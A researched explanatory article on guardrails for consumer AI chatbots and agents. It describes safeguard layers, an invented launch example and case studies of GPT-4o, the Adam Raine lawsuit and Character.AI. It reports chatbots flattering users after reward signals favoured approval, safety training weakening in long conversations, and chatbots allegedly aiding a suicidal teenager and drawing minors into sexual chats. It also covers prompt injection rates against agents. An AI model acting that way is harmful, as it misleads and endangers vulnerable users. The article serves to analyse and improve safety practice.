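# Guardrails for AI agents and chatbots in consumer products: what is designed and what is in place at launch

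## What guardrails are and how an AI product reaches launch

A chatbot is a program that answers a person's messages in everyday language. It runs on an AI model that a developer has trained on large amounts of text and other data. An AI agent uses the same kind of model to carry out tasks through tools, accounts or a computer, with little step-by-step instruction. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says in *Trustworthy agents in practice* that the difference is that an agent works in a loop. It makes a plan, takes a step, checks the result and changes course if necessary, and repeats this until it has finished or has a question for the user. The boundary between chatbots and agents is blurry, so researchers have to choose where to draw it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) counted a product as an agent only if it could reliably use tools at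 least three times on its own and could change things on a computer as well as read them. Many consumer products are both chatbot and agent, since one chat window may answer a question and then place an order.

A guardrail, or safeguard, is any measure that limits what an AI product says, does or can access, or that limits the damage when it makes a mistake. Developers train model-level safeguards into the model, such as refusing a request, and build product-level safeguards around it, such as a filter, an age check or a spending limit. One model can therefore be reasonably safe in one product and unsafe in another. The World Economic Forum's *Why we need to make safety the product to build better bots* criticizes public debate for focusing on models and neglecting the products people use. The product around the model matters even more for agents, because a well-trained model can still do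 harm through a tool with too much power. Anthropic divides an agent into the model, the "harness" (the instructions and limits under which the model runs), the tools, and the environment, which includes files and websites.

### The layers of safeguards

Developers add the first guardrails during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the answers they rate highly. In adversarial training, the developer writes attacks and trains the model to refuse them. The effects of both methods stay with the model in any product that uses it, but both leave gaps. For example, people tend to like agreement, so a model that learns from their ratings may flatter them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) lists this fault as sycophancy.

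Attackers also keep finding wordings that the training did not cover. One method is prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in a web page, email or file as an instruction. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that, by developers' own figures up to mid-2025, such attacks succeeded about half the time when the attacker had ten tries. In July 2026 the testing firm Trajectory Labs found lower rates, which varied by developer, when it attacked coding agents that ran without permission checks. The attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's newest models and 19% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

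The next layer is the developer's instructions, standing text that the model receives before the user's first message. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that files expense claims, with instructions to flag anything over $100 or never to submit a claim without the user's confirmation. A developer can rewrite this text in an afternoon, which makes it the easiest layer to fix. The instructions work only to the extent that the model follows them, and a prompt injection gives the model conflicting instructions.

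Filters are separate programs that check what goes into the model and what comes out. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes filters for off-topic requests, manipulation attempts, personal data in answers, and hateful or violent content, along with blocklists and length limits. Filters stop a good deal of accidental harm, but they use computing power and produce false refusals, where a safeguard blocks or interrupts a harmless request. A filter that reads one message at a time will also miss a harmful task split into innocent-looking pieces. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, the main agent by default starts work while the filters are still running. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* therefore recommends a blocking check for developers who want the result before the agent does anything costly or hard to reverse.

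An age check determines whether a person can use a product, or which version they get. Asking for a birth date stops only children who enter their real one. Software that estimates age from a face or from behaviour mistakes some children for adults and some adults for children. Checking an identity document is more reliable but less private. No age check makes the product itself safer for adults, or for teenagers who get past the check.

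Permissions limit what an agent can reach. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* says that its coding agent, Claude Code, can read files by default but must ask before changing any. Such limits are most reliable when ordinary software outside the model enforces them, because no prompt can change them there. Instagram's AI support chatbot shows the risk of weak limits. For months, hackers tricked it into resetting other people's passwords, according to a breach notification letter from Instagram's owner, Meta, reported by Whittaker (2026) in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*. The tool had failed to verify email addresses during the reset, exposing over 20,000 accounts (Muncaster, 2026, *Meta AI Bug Exposes Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts*). The trick worked only on accounts without two-factor authentication, an old safeguard unrelated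 to AI.

An approval step requires an agent to get the user's consent before it acts. It can cover nearly any action, but in practice people stop reading the requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one routine request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, and their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

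Anthropic ran this study on its own product to justify making the automated check the default. The testers also worked in an artificial project with nothing of their own at risk, so people guarding their own money may do better than 13.6%. These limitations don't explain the decline over a session as easily, and it fits data from normal use, where users approve 97% of single requests. But they reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents. Asking users rarely, about something they can judge, seems to work far better than asking often.

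A sandbox is a closed computing environment that limits what an agent can reach. It confines the effects of any mistake, including mistakes nobody foresaw, but it also blocks tasks that require the agent to email a stranger or spend money. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out that sandboxes also need upkeep, because developers must configure each new capability separately.

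The remaining layers act late. Through monitoring, the company watches the running product for signs of trouble. This can expose a repeat offender, but usually only after someone has been harmed. In human review, staff check flagged or unusual cases. OpenAI recommends it when an agent has failed several times in a row and before sensitive or irreversible actions. Staff catch things that software misses, but they cannot keep up with a chat service with millions of users. The off switch lets a user halt an agent or lets the company withdraw a feature from everyone. It prevents further actions but cannot undo a message already sent.

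Every guardrail sometimes fails, so developers layer several, an approach called defence in depth. Bengio and colleagues draw the layers as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. Suppose a filter and a reviewer each miss one bad message in ten. If their misses are unrelated, about one bad message in a hundred gets past both. But the reviewer adds no protection against wording that fools both, and attackers look for such wording.

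### From risk list to release: an invented example

A hypothetical company builds an agent that sells second-hand goods. The user photographs a bicycle and sets a minimum price. The agent writes the listing, answers buyers, agrees a price, takes the payment and books a courier. The stages are ordinary, and a planned safeguard can be lost at any of them.

The team begins with a risk list, which names possible harms, ranks them and gives each an owner. The list includes false descriptions of goods, sales below the user's lowest price, strangers learning the user's home address, and buyers who slip instructions to the agent into their messages. Nobody thinks of the location data that phones store in photographs. A harm missing from the list gets no owner, safeguard or test at any later stage. Borrowing a list from elsewhere in the company may not help. The safety frameworks that large developers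 publish deal mostly with dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that they put less emphasis on other harms, such as sexual images made without consent.

In the design stage, the team gives each listed risk a safeguard. OpenAI suggests rating each tool's risk by whether it only reads or also changes things, whether the user can undo the action, and how much money is involved. Reading a buyer's message rates low, while taking payment or giving out an address rates high. One engineer proposes that the user approve every sale. The product lead says no, because buyers would have to wait overnight while sellers sleep. That may well be the right decision, given how quickly people tire of approving things, but it removes a safeguard, and the reasons for it will matter if a sale goes wrong.

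Then employees try the product. Anthropic ran a similar trial in *Project Deal* (2026), in which 69 employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for a week with no human sign-off on any deal. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and participants rated the deals as fair. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. Another talked about moving into a new home, which the model had made up. Anthropic said the set-up does not reflect how it thinks agents should be deployed in the real world.

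Staff trials like this find blunders. They are poor at finding fraud, because colleagues rarely defraud each other, and they reveal nothing about how children would use the product. In the invented company, every tester is an adult employee, so the age check never comes up as a problem. When the schedule tightens, the team postpones the age check to the second version.

Red teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a system misbehave before the public can. Here the testers get a home address out of the agent by posing as a courier. The engineers adjust the address filter until it blocks every message the testers used, and mark the problem as solved. But the filter will still fail when ordinary buyers ask for the street in one message and the house number in the next. A repair therefore needs testing on attacks that the engineers have never seen. When the safety organisation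 Apollo Research attacked the automated check in Claude Code, it held back one set of attacks to test the repairs. Anthropic reported that the repaired check caught about half of the withheld attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

The product now reaches its launch gate, a condition it must meet before the company may release it. A gate's effectiveness depends on who can waive it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the chipmaker Nvidia requires a business unit leader to approve models at the fourth of its five risk levels and an independent committee to approve those at the fifth. In the invented company, the person who signs off is also responsible for the launch date. The gate requires an approval step on sales above $200. The step works, but trial users found it annoying, so the product ships with the step turned off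 by default, and the form still lists the condition as met. Commercial pressure of this kind is harder to document than to imagine.

A staged release goes to a small group first and widens as evidence comes in. Anthropic released the automated check in Claude Code this way. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) records that the check opened as a preview on one subscription plan in March 2026 and reached all users on July 10. It became the default on several plans in August. When the selling agent is released in stages, it starts with 500 users, and two employees read every sale before it goes through and catch many errors. They cannot read every sale at half a million users, so the review stops, and later users don't have a safeguard that was partly responsible for the good results in the first stage.

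The remaining safeguard is monitoring after release. OpenAI advises developers to begin with privacy and content safety and then add guardrails in response to real failures. There is hardly any other way to handle harms that nobody could have predicted. But for a harm already on the risk list, following this advice means that the first customers do the testing, as happens when the age check is left for the second version. Monitoring also needs someone with the time to read the alerts and the authority to use the off switch.

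### Five states of a safeguard on launch day

In the story, five safeguards are missing or weakened, each in a different way. The classification below is original to this reference and does not come from any law or industry standard.

| State on launch day | Meaning | Example from the selling agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned | Nobody designed it, because nobody foresaw the harm or tested for it | Nothing removes location data from photographs |
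| Declined | Someone proposed it inside the company, and the company turned it down | The product lead rejects approval of every sale |
| Deferred | The company designed or promised it, but scheduled it for after launch | The age check waits for the second version |
| Partial | It shipped, but off by default or only for some users or versions | Approval of sales above $200 works once the user finds the setting |
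| Ineffective | It was switched on and failed in ordinary use | The address filter passes a street and a house number in separate messages |

The states describe what happened without assigning blame. Rejecting a bad safeguard is good management, and failing to foresee an obvious harm may be worse than postponing protection against a remote one. Customers can't tell a safeguard that was declined from one that was never planned, because the difference shows up only in internal records or testimony. Deferring a safeguard without setting a date comes close to declining it.

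### How to weigh the evidence

How reliable a claim is therefore depends largely on who makes it and what that person could know. A lawsuit complaint contains unproven allegations. Lawyers write it to win, and they choose which company emails it may quote. Press reports based on unnamed employees or leaked documents need similar care, though a document that a reporter has seen in full is stronger evidence than a description of it.

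When a company admits something against its interest, as Meta did in its letter about the Instagram accounts, there is little reason to doubt the admission, and often nobody outside the company could have known it. The same letter is weak evidence about anything it leaves out. Statements in a company's favour call for more caution. Anthropic's figures on approval steps are detailed and plausible, but they also support a decision that Anthropic had already made.

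An outside test is usually better evidence of whether a safeguard works than claims by the company or its opponents, but it covers only one version, in one set-up, on one date. Anthropic commissioned the Trajectory Labs test and published the results. The test left out the safeguards built into Anthropic's and OpenAI's own browser extensions, and OpenAI had updated its competing product by the time Anthropic published. The results are therefore informative about those models in July 2026, but much less so about the products customers use today.

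A court makes findings of fact after both sides have had the chance to contest the evidence, and these findings carry the most weight on disputed facts. They are also the rarest kind of evidence and take the longest to get. Many rulings that make the news contain no such findings. A judge who lets a lawsuit go ahead has normally assumed, only for that decision, that the facts alleged in the complaint are true, and a settlement usually ends the case before the facts are decided.

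Missing public information is hard to interpret, because a company that publishes nothing about its sandbox may still have a good one. In their survey of agents, Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" when they could find no public information about a feature, and "None" only when its absence was confirmed.

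## ChatGPT and GPT-4o: a missing test and safeguards that weakened in long conversations

OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. It was ChatGPT's main model until GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025, and much of what outsiders know about ChatGPT's safeguards comes from failures during those fifteen months. The evidence varies in quality. The claims about the launch are allegations, with some support from employees' remarks. OpenAI has admitted in detail that an April 2025 update was faulty. The evidence about the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old user, comes from a lawsuit in which both sides have set out their case but no court has yet decided the facts.

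### The launch in May 2024

Adam's parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. Their lawyers at Edelson PC filed a longer version, the *First Amended Complaint*, on October 22 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says*, 2025). In it, the family alleges that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, but Altman moved the launch to May 13 after learning that Google would present a new model on May 14. They allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to meet the date, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming. The family said the new date "made proper safety testing impossible" (Los Angeles Times, 2025).

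The allegation has some support from inside OpenAI. According to the complaint, one employee said that the company planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe, and added: "We basically failed at the process." The preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks before a release, reportedly called the process "squeezed". The lawsuit reports these remarks second-hand. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, resigned the day after the launch. Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on the dangers of much more powerful AI, followed within days and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The resignations are consistent with the allegation but don't prove it. Leike's most specific grievance in the complaint is that his team lacked computing power for its research, which is a different problem from a rushed test of a chatbot.

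It is also unclear how much a longer testing period would have helped a user like Adam. Preparedness tests cover dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so another month of them would not have shown how the model responds to an unhappy teenager. Extra red teaming might have, but only if the testers had held very long conversations.

Five days before the launch, OpenAI also changed its written rules for ChatGPT. In guidelines from July 2022, it had told the model to refuse self-harm content with an answer such as "I can't answer that". In the new rules, called the Model Spec, it told the model to give people a space to feel heard, to point them to crisis resources, and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on risky situations, where the rules still barred the model from encouraging or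 enabling it. The family alleges that OpenAI made both changes to keep people talking.

OpenAI published these rules, so their wording is easy to check, but their motive and effect are harder to establish. The 2022 rule, as Edelson PC reproduces it, covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. The family reads this as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but it does not clearly apply to someone who says they feel suicidal. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it had trained its models since early 2023 to answer such people with empathy and steer them towards help. If so, the practice changed well before the written rule did. The Decoder described a leaked strategy paper from January 2025 in which OpenAI listed "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT. The paper hints at OpenAI's commercial aims, but it does not explain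 why the company rewrote a rule on self-harm eight months earlier.

Staying in the conversation can reasonably be defended, because a flat refusal may leave a person in crisis with nobody to talk to. In September 2025 a group of clinicians proposed a middle course: ChatGPT should immediately say that it is not human and direct the person to someone they trust or, in the United States, to the 988 crisis line. Telling a model never to leave such a conversation, without testing how it behaves after several hundred messages, is much harder to defend.

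### The update of April 2025

OpenAI regularly updates the model behind ChatGPT without renaming the model. By May 2025 the company had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. One of these, released over April 24 and 25, 2025, made the model noticeably more flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

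The problem arose in training, where OpenAI combines several scores, called reward signals, to decide which kinds of answer to encourage. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and these ratings can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

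Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations of subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat. Safety evaluations, which can block a launch, concentrated on malicious users, though OpenAI also tests answers to high-stakes questions about suicide and health. In an A/B test, which compares versions of a product on real users, the small number of people who tried the new model seemed to like it. Experienced staff also spent time talking to it, which the company calls a "vibe check". Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly raise sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

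OpenAI had no test that measured sycophancy before a launch, although staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and the company's Model Spec explicitly discouraged flattery. Other staff were researching emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

The A/B test was a poor substitute because OpenAI judges these tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to the training. A model that has learned to win users' approval in training will also do well on a test that partly measures approval.

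OpenAI released the update despite a few experts' unease because the trial users had responded well, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call". Its review uses "we" throughout and names nobody, so outsiders don't know who made the decision or whether anyone argued for a delay.

By Sunday, April 27, the problem was obvious. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and some of them would have used the faulty model for four or five days. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle.

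OpenAI promised to add a test for sycophancy and to treat problems with personality, reliability or deception as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgment. It also conceded that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier, and that it had not made this use a primary focus. Adam Raine, who had used ChatGPT this way, died on April 11, two weeks before the update. The update therefore could not have contributed to his death, and his family's case concerns the earlier version of GPT-4o.

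### What OpenAI's systems flagged in Adam Raine's conversations

Adam started using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and within months was telling it about his anxiety and suicidal thoughts. His family alleges that it gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from turning to them and offered to draft a farewell note.

OpenAI's moderation filter scores messages and images by how likely they are to involve self-harm. Edelson PC alleges that the filter flagged 377 messages in Adam's conversations, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than twenty a week by April 2025. ChatGPT's memory, a feature that keeps details from one chat to the next, had recorded that he was 16. The family says that no flag ever led ChatGPT to end a conversation, and that OpenAI could have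 sent such conversations to human reviewers but chose not to. The family also points out that ChatGPT does refuse requests for copyrighted books and song lyrics.

The family alleges that the filter also missed a photograph Adam uploaded on the night he died, scoring it 0% for self-harm although months of earlier messages made its meaning clear.

These claims are precise enough that the evidence should eventually confirm or refute them. The family found the conversations by searching Adam's devices, which does not show whether OpenAI's own records contain the same scores, made at the time. The timing matters because scores first calculated after his death could not have triggered anything.

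OpenAI published its account of ChatGPT's crisis safeguards on August 26, 2025, the day the family sued. It said ChatGPT refers people who express suicidal intent to 988 in the United States and to Samaritans in Britain, and that a filter blocks answers that go against the model's safety training. OpenAI admitted that the filter sometimes rated messages as less serious than they were and let through content it should have blocked. A small team reviewed conversations in which users seemed to be planning to harm others, and could ban accounts or alert the police. OpenAI mentioned no such review for people who might harm themselves. It did not refer those cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. Privacy is a sensible reason not to involve the police, but a weaker reason not to have a trained reviewer read the conversation.

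### Why a safeguard can pass a short test and fail in a long conversation

In the same post, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI said it had learned this "over time", without saying when. It has not fully explained the cause, but the way chatbots work suggests several likely reasons.

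A model writes each answer by continuing one long text made up of the developer's instructions and the conversation so far. If a user sends an alarming message at the start, the text is short and looks much like the examples the developer used to train the model to be careful. Several hundred messages later, the instructions are a tiny part of the text, and most of the rest is a friendly exchange in which the model has gone along with the user. If the user once gave a harmless reason for a worrying question and the model accepted it, that reason may still be in the text and make the next worrying question look harmless too.

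The meaning of a message also depends on what came before. A question about medicine or a relative's work schedule is ordinary from most people but alarming from someone who talked about suicide last week. A filter that scores each message separately cannot distinguish these cases, and neither can a model in a new chat unless it has information about the earlier warning signs.

A long conversation also gives a model more chances to fail. Suppose that a model handles each risky message well 99% of the time, independently of the others. It would get a perfect score on a test of 100 single messages about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), but over 300 risky messages it would have about a 95% chance of giving at least one bad answer (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Messages in a real conversation are not independent, because a bad answer becomes part of the text that the model continues, which probably makes another one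 more likely.

The August 2025 system card for GPT-5, which Edelson PC cites, suggests the size of the effect. It includes GPT-4o's results on requests for self-harm instructions. According to the complaint, GPT-4o responded safely to 100% of single prompts but only 73.5% of conversations with several turns. The family infers that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely on single prompts before its launch. This is plausible, and OpenAI's long May 2025 description of its launch process includes no test of long conversations. But the GPT-5 system card is only indirect evidence of how OpenAI tested GPT-4o in May 2024. The conversations may also have been harder than the single prompts in other ways, so length may explain only part of the drop.

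OpenAI announced the missing test in *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 27, 2026), 21 months after it released GPT-4o. The new evaluations simulate extended conversations about mental health.

### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI answered the lawsuit on November 25, 2025, calling Adam's death a tragedy and denying that ChatGPT had caused it (Claims Journal, 2025). Adam had told the chatbot that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that people he trusted had ignored him when he repeatedly reached out to them. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

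OpenAI also blamed misuse. The IBTimes UK article *Adam Raine*, citing NBC News, said the company relied on its user agreement, which barred teenagers from using ChatGPT without a parent's permission and barred everyone from discussing suicide with it or bypassing its protections. OpenAI also argued that Section 230, a US law that shields online services from some lawsuits, blocks the family's claims. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

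If OpenAI has described Adam's history accurately, it will be harder for the family to prove that the chatbot caused his death. But that history says little about whether the safeguards worked, because crisis safeguards exist mainly for people with such a history. The hundred referrals, if the transcripts confirm them, are evidence that one safeguard operated often. A safeguard that usually works but sometimes fails would also produce many referrals, and counting them doesn't show how ChatGPT answered in between. The argument from the user agreement seems the weakest defence of the product, because OpenAI had written rules for how the model should respond when people discussed suicide, so it plainly expected them to do so.

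The public cannot yet judge most of this. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI accused the family of quoting the chats selectively and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. It added in December that the family wanted to keep only part of them sealed.

On January 30, 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered the coordination of 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health, including the Raines', according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). In August, a judge appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that four more private suits followed in October, the same week that eight states sued OpenAI, and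 that the lawyers expect the four to join the coordinated proceeding.

### Safeguards added from September 2025

In August 2025, before the lawsuit, OpenAI introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions and admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It made larger changes afterwards. The best evidence that OpenAI could have made a change earlier is that it already had the necessary parts or finished the work very quickly once it decided to. Neither shows what the work would have cost or how well an earlier version would have performed.

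- September 2025, parental controls. Parents can link their account to their teenager's, limit how the teenager uses ChatGPT and receive an alert at signs of acute distress. OpenAI said in late August that the controls were coming "soon" and released them in September, so they were very probably feasible long before. They depend on parents to find them and turn them on. Edelson PC cited a *Washington Post* reporter who got around them within minutes, and claimed that they do not alert parents to talk of self-harm, which conflicts with OpenAI's description. In February 2026 OpenAI reported "encouraging engagement from families", with no figures on how many families use them or how many alerts were correct.

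- September 2025, routing of sensitive conversations. In OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, the company announced that it would send these conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. It had offered such models since September 2024, so half of the system existed during Adam's last months. The other half, reliably picking out the right conversations, is less certain, given that OpenAI's filter underestimated some of them. The Decoder reported OpenAI's figures for an updated GPT-5 that autumn: the share of suicide-related answers that met its standards rose from 77% to 91%, and the model was more than 95% reliable in long conversations. These figures cover the model as a whole. OpenAI's 2026 posts on mental health give no separate result for routing.

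- January 2026, age prediction. The system estimates from account signals whether a user is under 18 and, if so, applies stricter limits on sexual role play, self-harm and other content. TestingCatalog reported that the release was under way by January 21, with the European Union to follow. Whether OpenAI could have built a good version earlier is unclear, because the version it did build makes many mistakes. It classed minors as adults about 12% of the time in testing, or roughly one in eight, according to The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI's Adult Mode Hits Second Delay Over Child Safety Concerns* (2026), an article from a news site that has since closed. Adults have had the opposite problem, as TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported, and must verify their age, for instance with a selfie, to get out of the teenage version. For Adam, prediction should have been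 unnecessary if ChatGPT's memory really had recorded his age.

- May 7, 2026, contact with a trusted person. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature for adults, who nominate another adult. If the filter detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person. Trained reviewers then examine the conversation and decide whether to send a short notice, which leaves out what the user wrote. By August 2025 OpenAI already had a filter for self-harm and a team reviewing threats to others, so a basic version looks feasible by then. OpenAI aims to complete each review within an hour. It has not said how often it meets this aim or how many cases the system misses. The feature also requires people to plan for a crisis in advance, and a 16-year-old cannot use it.

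- May 14, 2026, safety summaries. These are short, temporary notes that carry a serious warning from one chat into later ones. ChatGPT's memory already carried personal details between chats in GPT-4o's time, so the basic technique was available, though writing accurate notes about a person's state of mind is harder than remembering a hobby. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. Reviews of the summaries gave them 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy.

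The May 2026 improvements are hard to interpret because OpenAI did not publish the starting rates. A model that was already more than 95% reliable in long conversations could not give safe answers 50% more often, so the later test must have been much harder or measured something else. OpenAI did say that it chose challenging cases, which makes the earlier 95% less reassuring than it sounded. All of these figures come from OpenAI's own tests with simulated conversations and do not measure how people in distress have fared.

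Outside testing would help most with teenagers. OpenAI now places accounts it believes belong to under-18s in a version called ChatGPT for Teens, which has more content limits and behaves less like a human. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky welcomed the approach on behalf of Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, and asked for evidence that the protections work.

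OpenAI has also felt pressure to loosen its stricter safeguards. In October 2025 Altman wrote that the restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people with no mental health problems. He promised to relax them and to allow erotica for verified adults. But by March 2026 OpenAI had postponed the adult version twice and set no new date. The Daily Perspective connected the delay to the errors in age prediction. If that is right, OpenAI held back a product because a safeguard was not ready, which is how a launch gate should work.

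### The state of each missing safeguard

The table gives the state of each safeguard when GPT-4o launched, unless it gives another date. A few of the classifications are debatable. OpenAI's staff had foreseen sycophancy, but nobody had built a launch test for it, so the test counts as unplanned. The refusal rule counts as declined, the closest category, because OpenAI dropped a rule it already had. OpenAI may have considered parental controls or trusted contacts years before it mentioned them publicly, and any internal documents that emerge in the lawsuits could show that some safeguards listed as unplanned were deferred or declined.

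| Safeguard | State | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More time for red teaming | Declined | The family's allegation that Altman overruled staff |
| Test of long conversations | Unplanned | Inference from scores that OpenAI published later |
| Refusal rule for self-harm content | Declined | OpenAI's published rules; the rule's scope is in dispute |
| Sycophancy test, April 2025 | Unplanned | OpenAI's admission |
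| Test of emotional reliance, April 2025 | Deferred | OpenAI's admission that its research had not reached the launch process |
| Holding back the April 2025 update | Declined | OpenAI's admission |
| Training to steer people towards help, up to August 2025 | Ineffective | OpenAI's admission about long conversations; allegation in Adam's case |
| Filter for self-harm content, up to August 2025 | Ineffective | OpenAI's admission that it missed some serious content |
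| Human review of dangerous conversations, August 2025 | Partial | OpenAI described it only for threats to others |
| Extra protections for teenagers, August 2025 | Partial | OpenAI applied them when it knew that a user was under 18 |
| Age prediction | Unplanned | No known plan at launch |
| Parental controls | Unplanned | Earliest known plan from August 2025 |
| Routing to reasoning models | Unplanned | Earliest known plan from September 2025 |
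| Contact with a trusted person | Unplanned | OpenAI was still exploring the idea in August 2025 |
| Warnings carried between chats | Unplanned | OpenAI was still researching this in August 2025 |

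## Character.AI and Meta AI: companion chatbots opened to teenagers

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a general assistant, but users like Adam Raine confided in it. Companies design companion chatbots for that role. Each has a name and a personality, and people use it more for conversation than for help with a task. The start-up Character.AI opened such a service in 2022, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, released its own AI characters in early 2024. Both companies let teenagers chat with these characters but later stopped, Character.AI in November 2025 and Meta, at least temporarily, in early 2026.

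Character.AI built most of its protections for minors after a bereaved mother sued it. According to internal messages, Meta's safety staff argued unsuccessfully for protections around the time of the launch. Meta's written rules also allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children.

### Character.AI's origin and launch

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character.AI in November 2021 after working on chatbots at Google. De Freitas had led the design of Meena, an experimental chatbot that Google later renamed LaMDA. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that Google executives had repeatedly declined to release the chatbot, at least once because it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Google may also have had commercial reasons, since a large company has more to lose from an embarrassing chatbot than a start-up does. The reported objection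 concerned safety and fairness in general, not the risks to lonely teenagers. Still, the founders knew that a much larger company had judged similar technology unready for the public.

Character.AI released its test version on September 16, 2022. Users write a description and a greeting for a character, publish it, and chat with characters other people have made. They can rate each reply from one to four stars, which mainly affects that character but also influences the service as a whole. Like the thumbs-up ratings OpenAI used in training, these ratings reward replies that people enjoy, regardless of how those replies affect the user over several months.

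Character.AI's early service filtered pornographic content and displayed a reminder that characters make things up. It had no separate version for teenagers, no parental controls and no crisis message for someone who mentioned suicide. It checked users' ages by asking them. As late as December 2024, anyone who gave an age of at least 13 could sign up, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*.

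Anyone could publish a character, so the company also relied on finding bad ones after they were published. In 2024 it removed an imitation of a murdered young woman after her father complained. The same year, it removed one of Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old who had died by suicide, after a newspaper found it. In 2025 users held nearly 3,000 chats with a character based on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein before the company took it down. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, warns that letting anyone create characters may expose young people to unsuitable content.

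### The Garcia case

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. For several months he had been talking to a Character.AI chatbot that played Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, and had become emotionally attached to it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in federal court in October 2024. According to Common Sense Media's (2024) summary of the complaint, she alleged that the company and its founders had knowingly designed a predatory chatbot and marketed it to children. She also alleged that the service lacked proper safeguards and used addictive features to keep people talking.

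In May 2025 a judge let most of the case go ahead, treating the app as a product for that purpose. The judge did not decide whether Garcia's allegations were true. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several related ones on undisclosed terms. The settlement probably means there will be no trial on what the filters caught in Sewell's chats or what Character.AI knew about him.

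Another family links an earlier death to Character.AI. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023 after confiding suicidal thoughts to one of the service's chatbots. Her family alleges that other characters drew her into sexual conversations. The company announced the first of the changes described below eleven months after her death.

### Protections added from October 2024

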